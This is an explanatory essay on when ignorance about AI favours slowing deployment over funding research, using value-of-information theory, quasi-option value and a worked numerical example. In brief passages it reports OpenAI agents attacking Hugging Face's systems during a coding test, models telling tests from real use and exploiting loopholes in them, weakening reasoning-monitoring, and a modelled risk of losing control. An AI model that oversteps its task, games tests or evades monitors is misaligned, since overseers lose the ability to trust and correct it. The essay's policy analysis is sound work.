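# When ignorance about AI justifies slowing deployment rather than funding more research

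## What follows from admitting that AI is poorly understood

Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is, but many of them agree that nobody understands AI systems well. One response is to fund research into how the systems work and what harm they may do. The other is to slow deployment by delaying a system's release or temporarily capping the scale of its use. Economists and decision theorists have long studied the choice between acting now and waiting when the decision-maker may learn something useful in the meantime. Their methods help determine when each policy is appropriate and when the two are the same in practice.

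Deployment means putting an AI system into real use at any scale, from a trial in one hospital to a worldwide launch. It is separate from developing or training the system. Slowing deployment differs from permanently banning it, because whoever slows a release expects to decide again later.

### The admission and the two conclusions

Current AI models are poorly understood because of how developers make them. In deep learning, an algorithm works through very large amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts billions or trillions of numbers inside the model until its outputs fit a training objective. Nobody writes the rules that the finished model follows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, explains that the model's information is scattered across those numbers and that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads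 to a particular output (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). AI companies also acknowledge this lack of understanding. Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, one of the leading developers, describes AI in *An Alien Mind* as "grown more than designed". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in the same week that "no one fully understands the consequences of this" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

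Pachocki's admission is about the inner workings of the models, while Altman's is about the effects of using them. A hospital might know from long experience that a system does little harm without knowing how it works. Even an engineer who understands a system thoroughly might not foresee what millions of people will do with it. The effects are what count in a decision about deployment, and knowledge of the inner workings matters as far as it helps predict them.

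The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, is among those who conclude that the answer is research. In *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, Tsimerman (2026) describes mathematics as critical to a rigorous understanding of AI's theoretical foundations. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) make a fuller case in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which grew out of a meeting of more than 100 participants from 13 countries. They find that the current science of building trustworthy AI does not adequately cover some severe risks, and that investment in making AI more capable keeps outpacing investment in safety. They conclude that governments and companies must put more money into safety research, and faster.

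Pachocki concludes that developers should slow down. Training teaches a model to behave well in the situations it meets during training, but researchers have no satisfactory theory of how that behaviour carries over to new ones, so they have to check by observation. OpenAI mainly does this by monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before answering, and Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable as the company's models improve. He thinks no laboratory can responsibly keep scaling up its models at full speed for much longer, so he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers agree on shared safety standards.

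Pachocki writes about slowing development rather than deployment, as do many others who want to slow AI. Tribe (2026), in *Should we put the brakes on AI?*, reports that the chief executives of AI companies have called for international cooperation to slow AI development. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to delay the development of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. Such arguments apply to deployment only when the harm comes from use. Holding back a release does not prevent harm like that of July 2026, when OpenAI agents that were supposed to be solving a coding test attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face.

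Events at OpenAI in September 2026 suggest that admitting AI is poorly understood settles little by itself. Altman published his remark on a Tuesday in a preview of GPT-6 Astra, which the company released on the Thursday. Pachocki's essay, in which he expressed hope for slowdowns, appeared on the Sunday. People at the same firm shared much the same ignorance while launching a model and calling for restraint.

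### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers face a version of this problem that the safety report by Bengio and colleagues calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems become more capable from month to month, but evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess, and major legislation usually takes years. A government that acts early may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or even harmful, and that may be hard to remove. But waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

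Acting early can tie regulation to an incomplete measure. Some regulators decide which AI models need stricter oversight by the amount of computing power used to train them. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers, which a threshold based on training does not measure. Waiting also carries a risk, especially with open-weight models, whose numerical parameters anyone can download. Nobody can recall such a model once a developer has published it, so evidence of danger found a year later comes too late to prevent the release.

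Evidence comes slowly partly because laboratory tests are poor predictors of real behaviour. In one experiment described in the safety report, researchers adjusted language models to sound warm or empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as the more reliable versions. Developers also keep much of what they know private, including what data they trained on and what safety problems they encountered, so a government may lack evidence that already exists.

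The dilemma fairly describes two ways to go wrong, but it doesn't rank them and comes with no policy recommendations. Here, a government that "waits" lets deployment continue while it gathers evidence. In the economic literature on irreversible decisions, waiting usually means holding back the project and gathering evidence first. Advice to "wait for better evidence" can therefore support either release or delay, depending on what happens if nobody intervenes.

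### Four choices

Ignorance about AI does not by itself justify either funding more research or slowing deployment. Research is sensible only if it can produce findings in time to change someone's decision. Economists call the resulting improvement in the decision the value of information. Slowing deployment is sensible only if the possible harm is bad enough to justify giving up the benefits for a while, and if the delay achieves something. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of work by the economist Joshua Gans, argues that the case for a pause depends on learning about the harms during it.

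In a hypothetical pair of cases, one company wants to offer a homework assistant to a single school district from its own servers, and another wants to publish the parameters of a model with expert knowledge of biology. Researchers understand the two models equally badly. If something goes wrong with the assistant, the district can switch it off that afternoon. The second company can't recall the parameters once they are published, and it risks far greater harm. It would be odd to give both companies the same answer just because the gap in understanding is the same.

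Slowing deployment and funding more research are compatible, because whether to do research and whether to deploy in the meantime are separate questions. The Singapore Consensus leaves policy out of its scope, so it takes no position on the pace of deployment. Pachocki wants slowdowns as needed and more research on alignment, the problem of getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards. Answering yes or no to each question gives four choices.

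| | Without research | With research |
|---|---|---|
| Use the system now | Deploy | Deploy while researching |
| Do not use it now | Abandon | Hold back while researching |

Deploying AI without further research means accepting the current odds. Abandoning it means permanently giving up its benefits, which makes sense if the odds are bad and nothing we could learn would improve them. Most of the serious disagreement is over whether to deploy AI while research continues or hold it back until more is known, and a call for "more research" could mean either. Evidence can also come simply from waiting, for instance from experience in other countries or with older systems, so waiting counts as research here.

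### What decides between them

Every comparison involves the probability and size of the harm. The safety report finds robust evidence for some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media. For others, particularly those that depend on future abilities, it has to rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. In 2025, several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with extra safeguards, in effect judging that the remaining risk was small enough, whether or not anyone had quantified it.

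The possible harm has to be weighed against the benefits that a delay gives up. AI systems already do useful work in healthcare, education and scientific research, and they may also protect against some dangers. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training much more capable models quickly is the need for defences against other AI, and that there is only a narrow period in which to use the best models to secure critical computer systems. If he is right, a delay forgoes convenience and income and also leaves some dangers in place for longer.

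Much depends on whether anyone can reverse the deployment. A deployment is irreversible if nobody can withdraw it without unacceptable expense or disruption once the problem is known, and a harm is irreversible if nobody can repair it within the same limits. A company can, at least in principle, withdraw a service that runs on its own servers, but the harm the service has already done may remain.

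Research can affect the next decision only if its findings arrive in time, and the recent signs are discouraging. According to the safety report, testing models before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Pachocki doubts that researchers can soon develop a satisfactory theory of how trained behaviour carries over to new situations, at least without help from more powerful AI.

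The case for slowing deployment also depends on whether research can find the harm without deployment. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman built a model in which society learns about harms while it waits, and the model favours a slower rollout. Gans objects that people can hardly assess harms such as misinformation or the disruption of education until AI is in real use. Under his assumption, society learns nothing by waiting and has reason to deploy sooner, provided that it can undo the deployment or repair the ill effects. The two sides could agree about how little anyone knows today and still disagree about deployment, because they differ about how people learn of the harms.

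### A running example

A small numerical example makes these assumptions precise. The figures are hypothetical, and the unit could be a billion dollars or anything else that measures benefits and harms on one scale.

Suppose a planner who weighs everyone's benefits and harms must decide whether to deploy an AI technology in each of two periods. A company would often decide differently, because many of the harms of AI fall on people who are neither its customers nor its owners. Each period of deployment brings a benefit of 10, but if the technology is harmful, it also causes damage of 40. The technology is either harmful in both periods or harmless in both. At the start the planner does not know which, and puts the probability of harm at 0.2.

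| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| b | benefit of deployment per period | 10 |
| d | damage per period of deployment, if the technology is harmful | 40 |
| µ | probability that the technology is harmful | 0.2 |
| δ | what a payoff of 1 next period counts for now | 0.9 |
| λ | detection probability: the chance that research reveals a harm, if there is one, before the next decision | between 0 and 1 |

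The planner compares choices by their expected value, an average in which each outcome counts in proportion to its probability. A harmless technology yields 10 in a period. A harmful one yields 10 − 40 = −30. The expected value of deploying for one period is therefore 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2, or in a shorter form:

b − µd = 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2

Each period yields either 10 or −30, and 2 is roughly what the planner would gain per case over a long series of technologies with the same odds. Someone with a single technology and a strong dislike of large losses might reasonably refuse the gamble even though its average is positive. Some people also doubt that anyone can defend a figure such as 0.2 for AI, and some of them turn to the precautionary principle, which broadly favours caution when serious harm is possible but unproven.

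Payoffs in the second period are discounted, meaning they count for slightly less than payoffs in the first, because people generally prefer a benefit sooner and a later one may never arrive. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, an expected payoff of 2 next period is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 now. A planner who deployed in both periods, whatever happened in between, could expect 2 + 1.8 = 3.8 in present terms, compared with 0 from abandoning the technology.

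The remaining symbol, λ, is the probability that research exposes a harmful technology before the second period begins. For simplicity, research never mistakes a harmless technology for a harmful one. If research exposes harm, the planner can stop a reversible deployment at the end of the first period, but the damage from an irreversible one continues through the second.

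## What information is worth to a decision

In the running example, the planner can expect to gain 2 by deploying the technology for one period and 0 by not deploying it, so without more information the planner deploys. Research could reveal that the technology is harmful, in which case the planner would not deploy it. The value of the research is the expected value of deciding with its findings minus the expected value of deciding without them. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose for now that there is only one period and that the research is free and causes no delay.

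### Perfect and imperfect information

Suppose the planner can find out for certain, before deciding, whether the technology is harmful. With probability 0.8 it is harmless, and the planner deploys it and gains 10. Otherwise the planner doesn't deploy it and gets 0. The expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8, compared with 2 from deploying without knowing, so the knowledge is worth 6. Economists call this the expected value of perfect information. Since the planner would have deployed anyway, the knowledge changes the decision only if the technology is harmful. In that case it prevents a loss of 30, which again gives a value of 0.2 × 30 = 6.

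No research into the question can be worth more than 6, and most is worth less. Take a study that detects harm half the time (λ = 0.5) and, as before, raises no false alarms. Out of 1,000 technologies with the same odds, 200 are harmful and the study exposes 100 of them. The planner deploys the other 900, of which 100 are harmful. When the study finds nothing, then, the probability of harm falls from 0.2 to about 0.11. This revision of a probability in the light of evidence is a Bayesian update:

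probability of harm if nothing is found = µ(1 − λ) / (1 − µλ) = 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 0.11

Deployment at that probability has an expected value of about 5.6. The planner deploys in nine cases out of ten, so the overall expected value with the study is 5. Without the study it is 2, so the study is worth 3. For any planner who would otherwise deploy, such a study is worth λµ(d − b).

A study that costs 4 would be worth funding if it provided perfect information, which is worth 6. If it catches only half of the harm, it is worth 3 and loses 1 on average. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), a framework for choosing which AI trials to fund, therefore treats the value of perfect information as only an upper limit and considers what the specific experiment can reveal. In a shadow run, for example, an AI system works alongside the existing process while nobody relies on its output. The company sees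 the system's errors but not how much value it would add, so the run is worth nothing for estimating that value.

The value of a study also depends on how likely the planner thought harm was beforehand. In the example, the benefit equals the expected damage when the probability of harm is b/d = 0.25, so the planner deploys below that probability and holds back above it.

| Probability of harm before research | Best choice without research | Value of perfect information | Value of research that detects half of harm |
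|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Deploy | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | Deploy | 6 | 3 |
| 0.25 | Either | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| 0.3 | Hold back | 7 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | Hold back | 4 | 0 |

Both kinds of information are worth most to a planner who is indifferent between deploying and holding back. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (De Lara and Gossner, 2019) shows that this holds generally, because even a little information can break a tie. The value in the last row is zero because a planner who starts at 0.6 and hears that the study found nothing revises the probability to 0.43, which is still too high to deploy. This planner, like anyone who starts above 0.4, holds back whatever the study finds. Two people can therefore disagree about whether a modest study is worth having just because one of them is more worried to begin with. The study is worth 3 to the optimist at 0.2 but nothing to the pessimist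 at 0.6, who needs a more thorough one.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had already worked out a version but never published it.

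The proof compares someone who decides now with someone who decides after seeing the evidence. The first has to make a single choice that will stand whatever the evidence would have shown. The second can fit the choice to the result, and is still free to choose the same thing every time. In the running example, the uninformed planner's expected value of 2 is made up of 5 from the cases where the study would find nothing and −3 from the cases where it would expose harm. With the study in hand, the planner keeps the 5 and replaces the −3 with 0. In general, if v(a, k) is the amount that choice a contributes to the expected value through the cases with result k, then

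Σₖ maxₐ v(a, k) ≥ maxₐ Σₖ v(a, k)

On the left, the planner picks the best choice for each result and adds up the contributions, while on the right the planner picks one choice for all the results together. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares this to taxation. If each American state has the tax system that maximises its own residents' income, the national total cannot be lower than under the best uniform system.

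AI research can easily violate some of the theorem's premises. The information must be free, which means that getting it takes no money or time and gives up no opportunities. Research that delays a release is not free in this sense, since in the example each period of delay gives up an expected gain of 2. Finding out must also not change the facts or the available options. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates this with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until it is needed, and lights it to check that it works. Finally, decision-makers must be certain beforehand that they will update their probabilities correctly and then choose the best option.

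Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, adds that the theorem requires the evidence to be true and its possible results not to overlap. Ahmed and Salow give an example of overlapping results in which someone glances at an unmarked clock and can place the hand only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, it might be at 52, 53 or 54 as far as they can tell. Two of those three numbers are even, so a bet on "even" looks attractive, but it will lose because 53 is odd. When the hand is at an even position, a bet on "odd" is misleading in the same way, so anyone who had to bet after looking would do better not to look. The theorem can also fail for people who have no single set of probabilities.

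Even where the premises hold, the theorem is about averages. Pettigrew stresses that true evidence can mislead, as it can in the running example. A planner who puts the probability of harm at 0.3 would hold back without research. The study that detects half of harmful technologies is worth 2.5 to this planner, because it usually leads to the deployment of a harmless technology. But there is a 15 per cent chance that the technology is harmful and the study misses it, in which case the planner deploys a harmful technology that would have been held back without the study.

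### When research can improve a decision

Under Good's theorem, information can still be worth nothing. Research has value to a decision only if some possible result would change the choice, and that result arrives before the choice is made and while the alternatives are still available.

De Lara and Gossner prove that information has positive value if and only if there is some chance of a result that would make a currently best option no longer best. If the planner starts at a probability of 0.2 and a study could move it only to somewhere between 0.15 and 0.24, the planner will deploy regardless. The study is then worth nothing to this decision, even if it teaches researchers a great deal. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises designers of AI model tests to establish which decisions depend on a test before building it.

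Research can't improve a decision if its result arrives after the decision is made. For a planner who would otherwise deploy, a test that catches every harm but has a 50% chance of finishing in time is worth 3, the same as a test that always finishes in time but catches only half of the harms. The detection probability λ therefore covers both how good the research is and how quickly it finishes.

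Evidence can also be collected too early to help with a decision. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews, using human ratings of 2,611 recordings made between March and August 2026. The agent's reliability changed even when the firm had logged no change to the agent. They roughly estimate that after about five weeks, the uncertainty in a forecast based on old ratings is as large as the biggest change they saw around any update. The firm updated the agent in April and not again until mid-July, when ratings from late April were probably a poor guide to its reliability.

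A choice may be closed because nobody can reverse it, as when a company has already published a model's parameters, or because nobody has the power or the will to act. In Zhang and Esposito's model, a firm that cannot make repairs, or has fixed its repair schedule in advance, gains nothing from the money it spends evaluating its AI agent. They conclude that nobody can judge an evaluation budget separately from the repair budget. This conclusion comes from their model, and their data cannot confirm it. The interviewing agent became more reliable while the firm was evaluating it, but there was no unevaluated agent to compare it with.

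A government that pays for safety studies but cannot delay a release is in a similar position with regard to that release, as is a company that has already decided to launch whatever its testers find. In less extreme cases, the value of research is proportional to the chance that someone will act on it. If there is only a one-in-three chance that the authorities would act on a finding of harm, the study that was worth 3 is worth 1. Doubling that chance would be worth as much as doubling the detection probability, and it might be cheaper.

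These conditions can also turn a case for research into a case for delay. If a system cannot be withdrawn once it is released, and the research will finish after the planned release date, the results can inform the decision to release it only if someone postpones the release.

### A higher estimate of harm or a wider one

People who call an AI system poorly understood may mean that it is probably more dangerous than it looks, or only that the danger could be anywhere within a wide range. The difference matters to a risk-neutral planner, who cares about the average outcome and not about how far outcomes may stray from it.

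A higher average estimate of the probability of harm is a reason not to deploy. If the estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the expected value of deploying falls from 2 to −2, and the planner should hold back even if no research is under way. Learning that a test was unreliable can raise the estimate. Suppose a study that found no harm lowered the planner's estimate from 0.2 to 0.11, and the planner then learns that the study could not have detected any. The estimate returns to 0.2. Pachocki's warning that OpenAI's monitoring is becoming less reliable should likewise raise the estimates of anyone whose confidence depended on that monitoring.

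A wider range around the same average has a different effect. Suppose two groups of experts give different probabilities of harm, and the planner thinks each group is equally likely to be right.

| The two estimates | Expected value of deploying now | Value of learning which group is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 and 0.22 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.1 and 0.3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 and 0.4 | 2 | 3 |

Deployment is equally attractive in all three rows because the average is always 0.2. But the further apart the experts are, the more it helps to find out who is right. When they say 0.1 and 0.3, a planner who learns the answer deploys in one case, for an expected 6, and holds back in the other, which averages 3 instead of 2. When they say 0.18 and 0.22, the planner deploys either way, so learning the answer doesn't change the decision.

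Vaeth (2025), in *Imprecision Attenuates Updating*, proves a more general result that covers simple choices such as whether to buy a product of unknown quality. Information is at least as valuable to a less certain person as to a more certain one with the same average prior estimate, if both the prior beliefs and the errors in the evidence are symmetrical. The less certain person reacts more strongly to each piece of evidence and is also more likely to see extreme evidence. The symmetry requirement limits how well the result applies to AI, where many people fear a small chance of enormous harm.

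Uncertainty about the size of a failure can raise the average harm as well as widen the range of possible harm, and the first effect is easily mistaken for the second. Suppose the damage from a failure equals the square of its size. A failure of size 4 does damage of 16. If the size is equally likely to be 2 or 6, its average is still 4, but the average damage is (4 + 36) / 2 = 20. Even a risk-neutral planner should count that increase against deployment. A risk-averse planner would also object to the spread itself.

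For a risk-neutral planner, then, a wide spread of possible outcomes is primarily a reason to do research. It is a reason to delay deployment only because of quasi-option value, the extra value of waiting when we may learn something in the meantime.

### Research that makes the technology safer

One objection is that safety research informs the decision about deployment but may also produce safeguards that make the technology less harmful. Decision analysts have long treated these benefits separately, as the value of information and the value of control, though *Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations* brings both into one framework.

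The objection is sound, and the running example shows how much it can matter. Suppose research produces a safeguard that halves the damage from a harmful technology, from 40 to 20. The expected value of deployment rises from 2 to 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6. The research is therefore worth 4, more than the study that detects half of harmful cases, even though it doesn't show whether the technology is harmful or change the decision to deploy. Better safeguards also make information less valuable. With this one, a harmful technology loses 10 instead of 30, so the value of perfect information drops from 6 to 2. A safeguard can also change the decision, since a planner who puts the probability of harm at 0.3 would have held back without it but can now expect to gain 4 by deploying.

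Whether safeguards justify a delay depends on how fast research produces them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer whose safety research steadily lowers the monthly chance of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Without safeguards, the most advanced model in the scenario would carry about 57 times the risk the regulator allows. If the developer devotes all its computing power to safety, research halves the risk every 2.9 months and brings it down to the limit after about 17 months. If research were half as productive, this would take about 34 months, but the regulator allows only 30 for all of development. The figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgements about risk, and Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces it.

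Research of this kind can be valuable without any slowdown in development. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a developer that moves computing power from customers to safety research while new capabilities arrive on their original dates. In this scenario, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent, but customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. The remaining 51 per cent risk would still be a strong argument for slowing down.

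Findings that come too late for one deployment may still help with another decision, such as how to design the next model. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) shows mathematically that information becomes more valuable when a further, separate decision can use it. But that decision has to meet the same three conditions, and a safeguard prevents harm only if someone installs it in time. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* sensibly advises that if a trial costs more than its information is worth to the decision, the company should run it only if it can state some other reason. Sponsors of a safety study that will finish after the release could likewise name the later decision or safeguard they expect it to serve.

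## What it is worth to wait for information

So far, the planner has been able to finish the research before deciding, without any delay. Research usually takes time, so the planner has to choose whether to deploy the technology in the meantime. Holding it back means losing its benefits for that period, while deploying it may be irreversible.

### When nobody can withdraw the technology

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher studied this choice for projects such as building on wild land. The economist Claude Henry studied it independently the same year. All three showed that anyone who ignores the chance of learning more later will underestimate the advantage of waiting and be too quick to build. Economists call this the irreversibility effect.

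In the running example, suppose that a technology deployed in the first period stays in use through the second, whatever anyone finds out. Research takes one period and is certain to reveal any harm (λ = 1). The planner compares three expected values:

- Deploy now: 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8
- Wait without research, then deploy: 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8
- Wait for the research, then deploy only if the technology is harmless: 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2

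Waiting without research only gives up the first period's gain of 2. Waiting is the best choice when it is combined with research, because the planner can then avoid deploying the technology in the one case in five in which it is harmful. The quasi-option value is the difference between the value of waiting with research and the value of waiting without it, 7.2 − 1.8 = 5.4. This equals the value of perfect information in the one-period case, 6, discounted because the information arrives one period later.

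People easily confuse this figure with the net gain from waiting, which is 7.2 − 3.8 = 3.4. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, found this confusion in an article by the economist Myrick Freeman, who had concluded that quasi-option value could be negative. Only the net gain from waiting can be negative. If the probability of harm were 0.05 instead of 0.2, deploying now would yield 15.2 and waiting for the research 8.55. The quasi-option value would still be positive, at 1.35, but the planner should deploy at once. Arrow and Fisher themselves wrote that an irreversible action may well be right; its irreversibility is a drawback to weigh against its benefits.

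Research is also worth less to the decision as a whole than the quasi-option value of 5.4. A planner without research would deploy and get 3.8, so research improves the outcome by 3.4. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that the two quantities are distinct and that one bounds the other. In an all-or-nothing choice like this one, the quasi-option value is at least as large as the value of information to the whole decision. Adding the quasi-option value to the benefits of waiting would count it twice, because a correctly calculated 7.2 already includes it. The quasi-option value is useful for correcting analyses that replace an uncertain future with its average and overlook the planner's ability to react to news.

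### When withdrawal is possible

If the planner can withdraw the technology after the first period, they can deploy it now, research it while it is in use, and keep it only if it proves harmless. The expected value is 2 + 0.9 × 8 = 9.2, which is 2 more than the expected value of waiting because the planner also receives the first period's gain.

| | Without research | With certain research |
|---|---|---|
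| Deploy now, withdrawal impossible | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Deploy now, withdrawal possible | 3.8 | 9.2 |
| Wait | 1.8 | 7.2 |

Research adds 5.4 if the planner waits and 5.4 if the planner makes a reversible deployment, but nothing once an irreversible deployment has begun. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann 1986) defines option value as the value of later information if one holds back minus its value if one goes ahead. For a reversible deployment, the difference is zero. It is also zero if no information is coming, as *Décision séquentielle et Principe de Précaution* (Treich 2000) points out. Anyone who cites option value as a reason to hold back an AI system therefore has to show both that the release would be hard to reverse and that useful findings are on the way.

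Most real deployments lie between the extremes, because withdrawal is possible but costly. Let k be the cost of withdrawing a harmful technology after the first period. The planner incurs it in one case out of five, a period from now, so deploying while doing research is worth 9.2 − 0.18k. This is better than waiting as long as k is below about 11, slightly more than one period's benefit. If k is above 30, the planner would leave even a harmful technology in use, since keeping it for a second period loses only 30. Such a deployment is irreversible in practice even if an engineer could switch the system off in a minute. Fisher and Hanemann likewise argue that technical reversibility matters less than whether reversing the decision could ever be worthwhile.

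The figure of 9.2 includes the damage done in the first period, but it is based on the assumption that the damage stops when the system is withdrawn. If the harm can continue after that, the ability to withdraw the system is worth less.

A deployment may also become irreversible only after a delay. A hospital, for example, might be able to give up an AI system for reading scans in its first year, but not once its doctors have lost the skill of reading them unaided. Deploying for the first year leaves time to act on early findings, so the prospect of learning might strengthen or weaken the case for holding back at the start. Fisher and Hanemann get an unambiguous answer only for what they call a critical period, when anyone who fails to act expects that acting later will never be worthwhile. The prospect of learning then always favours restraint. The hospital's managers can use and study the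 system until the critical period, provided they recognise it when it comes.

### Why bad news drives the value of waiting

The planner who waits gives up 2 now and avoids a later loss of 30 with probability 0.2. The expected value of avoiding that loss is 5.4 after discounting, so waiting wins by 3.4. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, derives a general rule of this form, in which an investor should commit to an irreversible project only if the cost of delay exceeds the product of the probability that the next period's news will reveal a mistake and the expected size of that mistake. Possible good news does not appear in the rule. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made this "bad news principle" a standard part of investment theory in their 1994 textbook.

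The good news can be left out of the comparison because a planner who waits and learns that the technology is harmless receives the same second-period benefit as one who deployed at the start. Suppose that a harmless technology will bring a benefit of 100 in the second period instead of 10. Deploying now is then worth 68.6 and waiting for research is worth 72. Both figures have risen by 64.8, so the gap is still 3.4.

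Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, considers a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year for ever. Widgets sell for $100 now, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50 with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building now has an expected net value of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. If the higher price were $250 instead of $150, both values would rise by $500, so waiting would still be worth $86 more. But if the lower price were $70 instead of $50, the firm should build now. In an experiment reported in *Investment under Uncertainty*, students and professional traders facing similar investment choices behaved broadly as the theory predicts.

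Only the benefits that would be lost through a delay count against delaying AI, such as a year of better medical treatment for patients. Benefits that will still be available afterwards are no reason to hurry, which weakens the common argument that AI should not be delayed because it may turn out to be enormously beneficial. Sometimes the loss is large. Pindyck mentions a firm whose rival is about to enter a market with room for only one, and the more a firm would lose by waiting, the less irreversibility should affect its decision. Pachocki raised the need to secure computer systems before attackers have better models, and missing that chance because of a delay would be a similar loss.

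Companies have their own reasons to delay deploying AI, but the risks they worry about may differ from the risks to the public. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can install an AI system throughout its business, run a limited pilot, or wait. A system installed today may capture only part of later improvements in AI unless the firm pays to rebuild it. Faster progress therefore can make it sensible to postpone full deployment, even as AI becomes more valuable. In this model, the risk of deploying early is that the firm pays for a system that becomes obsolete. The model leaves out harm to outsiders, so a firm's interest in keeping its options open offers the public little protection.

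### When deployment is a matter of degree

Publishing a model's parameters is close to an all-or-nothing choice. For such choices, the irreversibility effect holds whatever the planner's attitude to risk, because later information is useless after the irreversible choice and can only help after the reversible one. But a company that runs a model on its own servers can offer it to a thousand people or a hundred million, and Hanemann notes that some of his conclusions need to change when the decision-maker can choose intermediate levels.

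In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein worked out a test for how the prospect of better information should change the amount a planner deploys today. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) restates it. Let J(x, p) be the best expected future payoff if the planner deploys an amount x today and later believes that the probability of harm is p, and let Jₓ be the change in that payoff when x goes up slightly. If a graph of Jₓ against p is concave (bends downwards), the planner should deploy less today because better information is coming. If the graph is convex (bends upwards), the planner should deploy more.

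The running example passes the test for restraint. Suppose the planner can deploy to any share x of users now, can add more users next period, but cannot remove any. An extra user changes the future payoff only if the planner later wishes that user were not there, so

Jₓ = min(10 − 40p, 0)

Without research, p stays at 0.2 and Jₓ is 0, because the planner would have wanted that user next period anyway. With research that is certain to reveal the truth, Jₓ is 0 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2, an average of −6. Each unit deployed today therefore carries an expected future loss of 6, or 5.4 after discounting. That outweighs the immediate gain of 2, so the planner deploys to nobody. Research lowers the average because it moves p towards 0 or 1 and Jₓ is concave in p, so spreading out the values of p reduces the average of Jₓ.

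Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, show that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions, so his test can't determine whether the prospect of learning more justifies cutting emissions more or less at first. In the working-paper version, they put numbers into a climate model and found that for most values, the prospect of better information justified smaller initial cuts.

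Their result makes sense because, although nobody can take back the carbon dioxide already emitted, this limits future choices only if people would later want to emit less than nothing. After most bad news, they would just emit less than before. An AI service might be similar. If the worst plausible finding would lead a regulator to halve its use, the regulator loses no options by allowing moderate use today. The irreversibility effect arises only if some possible finding would make the planner want to undo more than is possible.

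### Harm that builds up with use

Using a technology today can also make the future worse without closing off any options. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, model a product whose harm depends on total exposure, as with asbestos or carbon dioxide. With AI, the harm might be the gradual loss of skills among people who rely on a system. People use an amount c₁ of the product in the first period and c₂ in the second, and then suffer damage of x(sc₁ + c₂), where s is the fraction of the earlier use that still does harm and x is unknown. Gollier and colleagues compare two societies that face the same risk, only one of which expects research to improve its estimate of x before the second period, and ask which should use less of the product today.

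The prospect of research gives the first society a reason to "learn then act", using the product freely now because it will later know whether it needs to cut back and by how much. Informed choices will make it better off on average, so it has less reason to worry about the future. But the prospect of research also gives it a reason to "act then learn", restricting use now as a way to save for a more variable future. Its future looks more variable today than that of a society that never learns, because it will use a lot after good news and little after bad.

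The balance depends on two features of people's preferences. Risk aversion is the dislike of a gamble compared with receiving its average for certain. Prudence is the tendency to save more when the future becomes more uncertain. Suppose that someone's well-being equals the square root of their consumption, and that next year they will consume either 4 or 16 units with equal probability. Their expected well-being is (2 + 4) / 2 = 3, which they could also get from 9 units for certain. Because they are risk averse, they would give up as much as one unit of the average of 10 to avoid the gamble. They are also prudent, because the gamble makes saving more attractive. An extra unit next year would add well-being at an average rate of about 0.19 if they face the gamble, but only 0.16 if they are sure of 10.

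Economists measure both from the derivatives of the function v that turns consumption into well-being:

risk aversion A = −v″/v′  prudence P = −v‴/v″

Gollier and colleagues find that the prospect of learning justifies more restraint today only if absolute prudence (P) is at least twice absolute risk aversion (A). This condition is also sufficient when the risk is small, when the damage can take only two values, or when the utility function (v) belongs to a commonly used family. For other preferences and risks, the prospect of learning may justify either more or less restraint.

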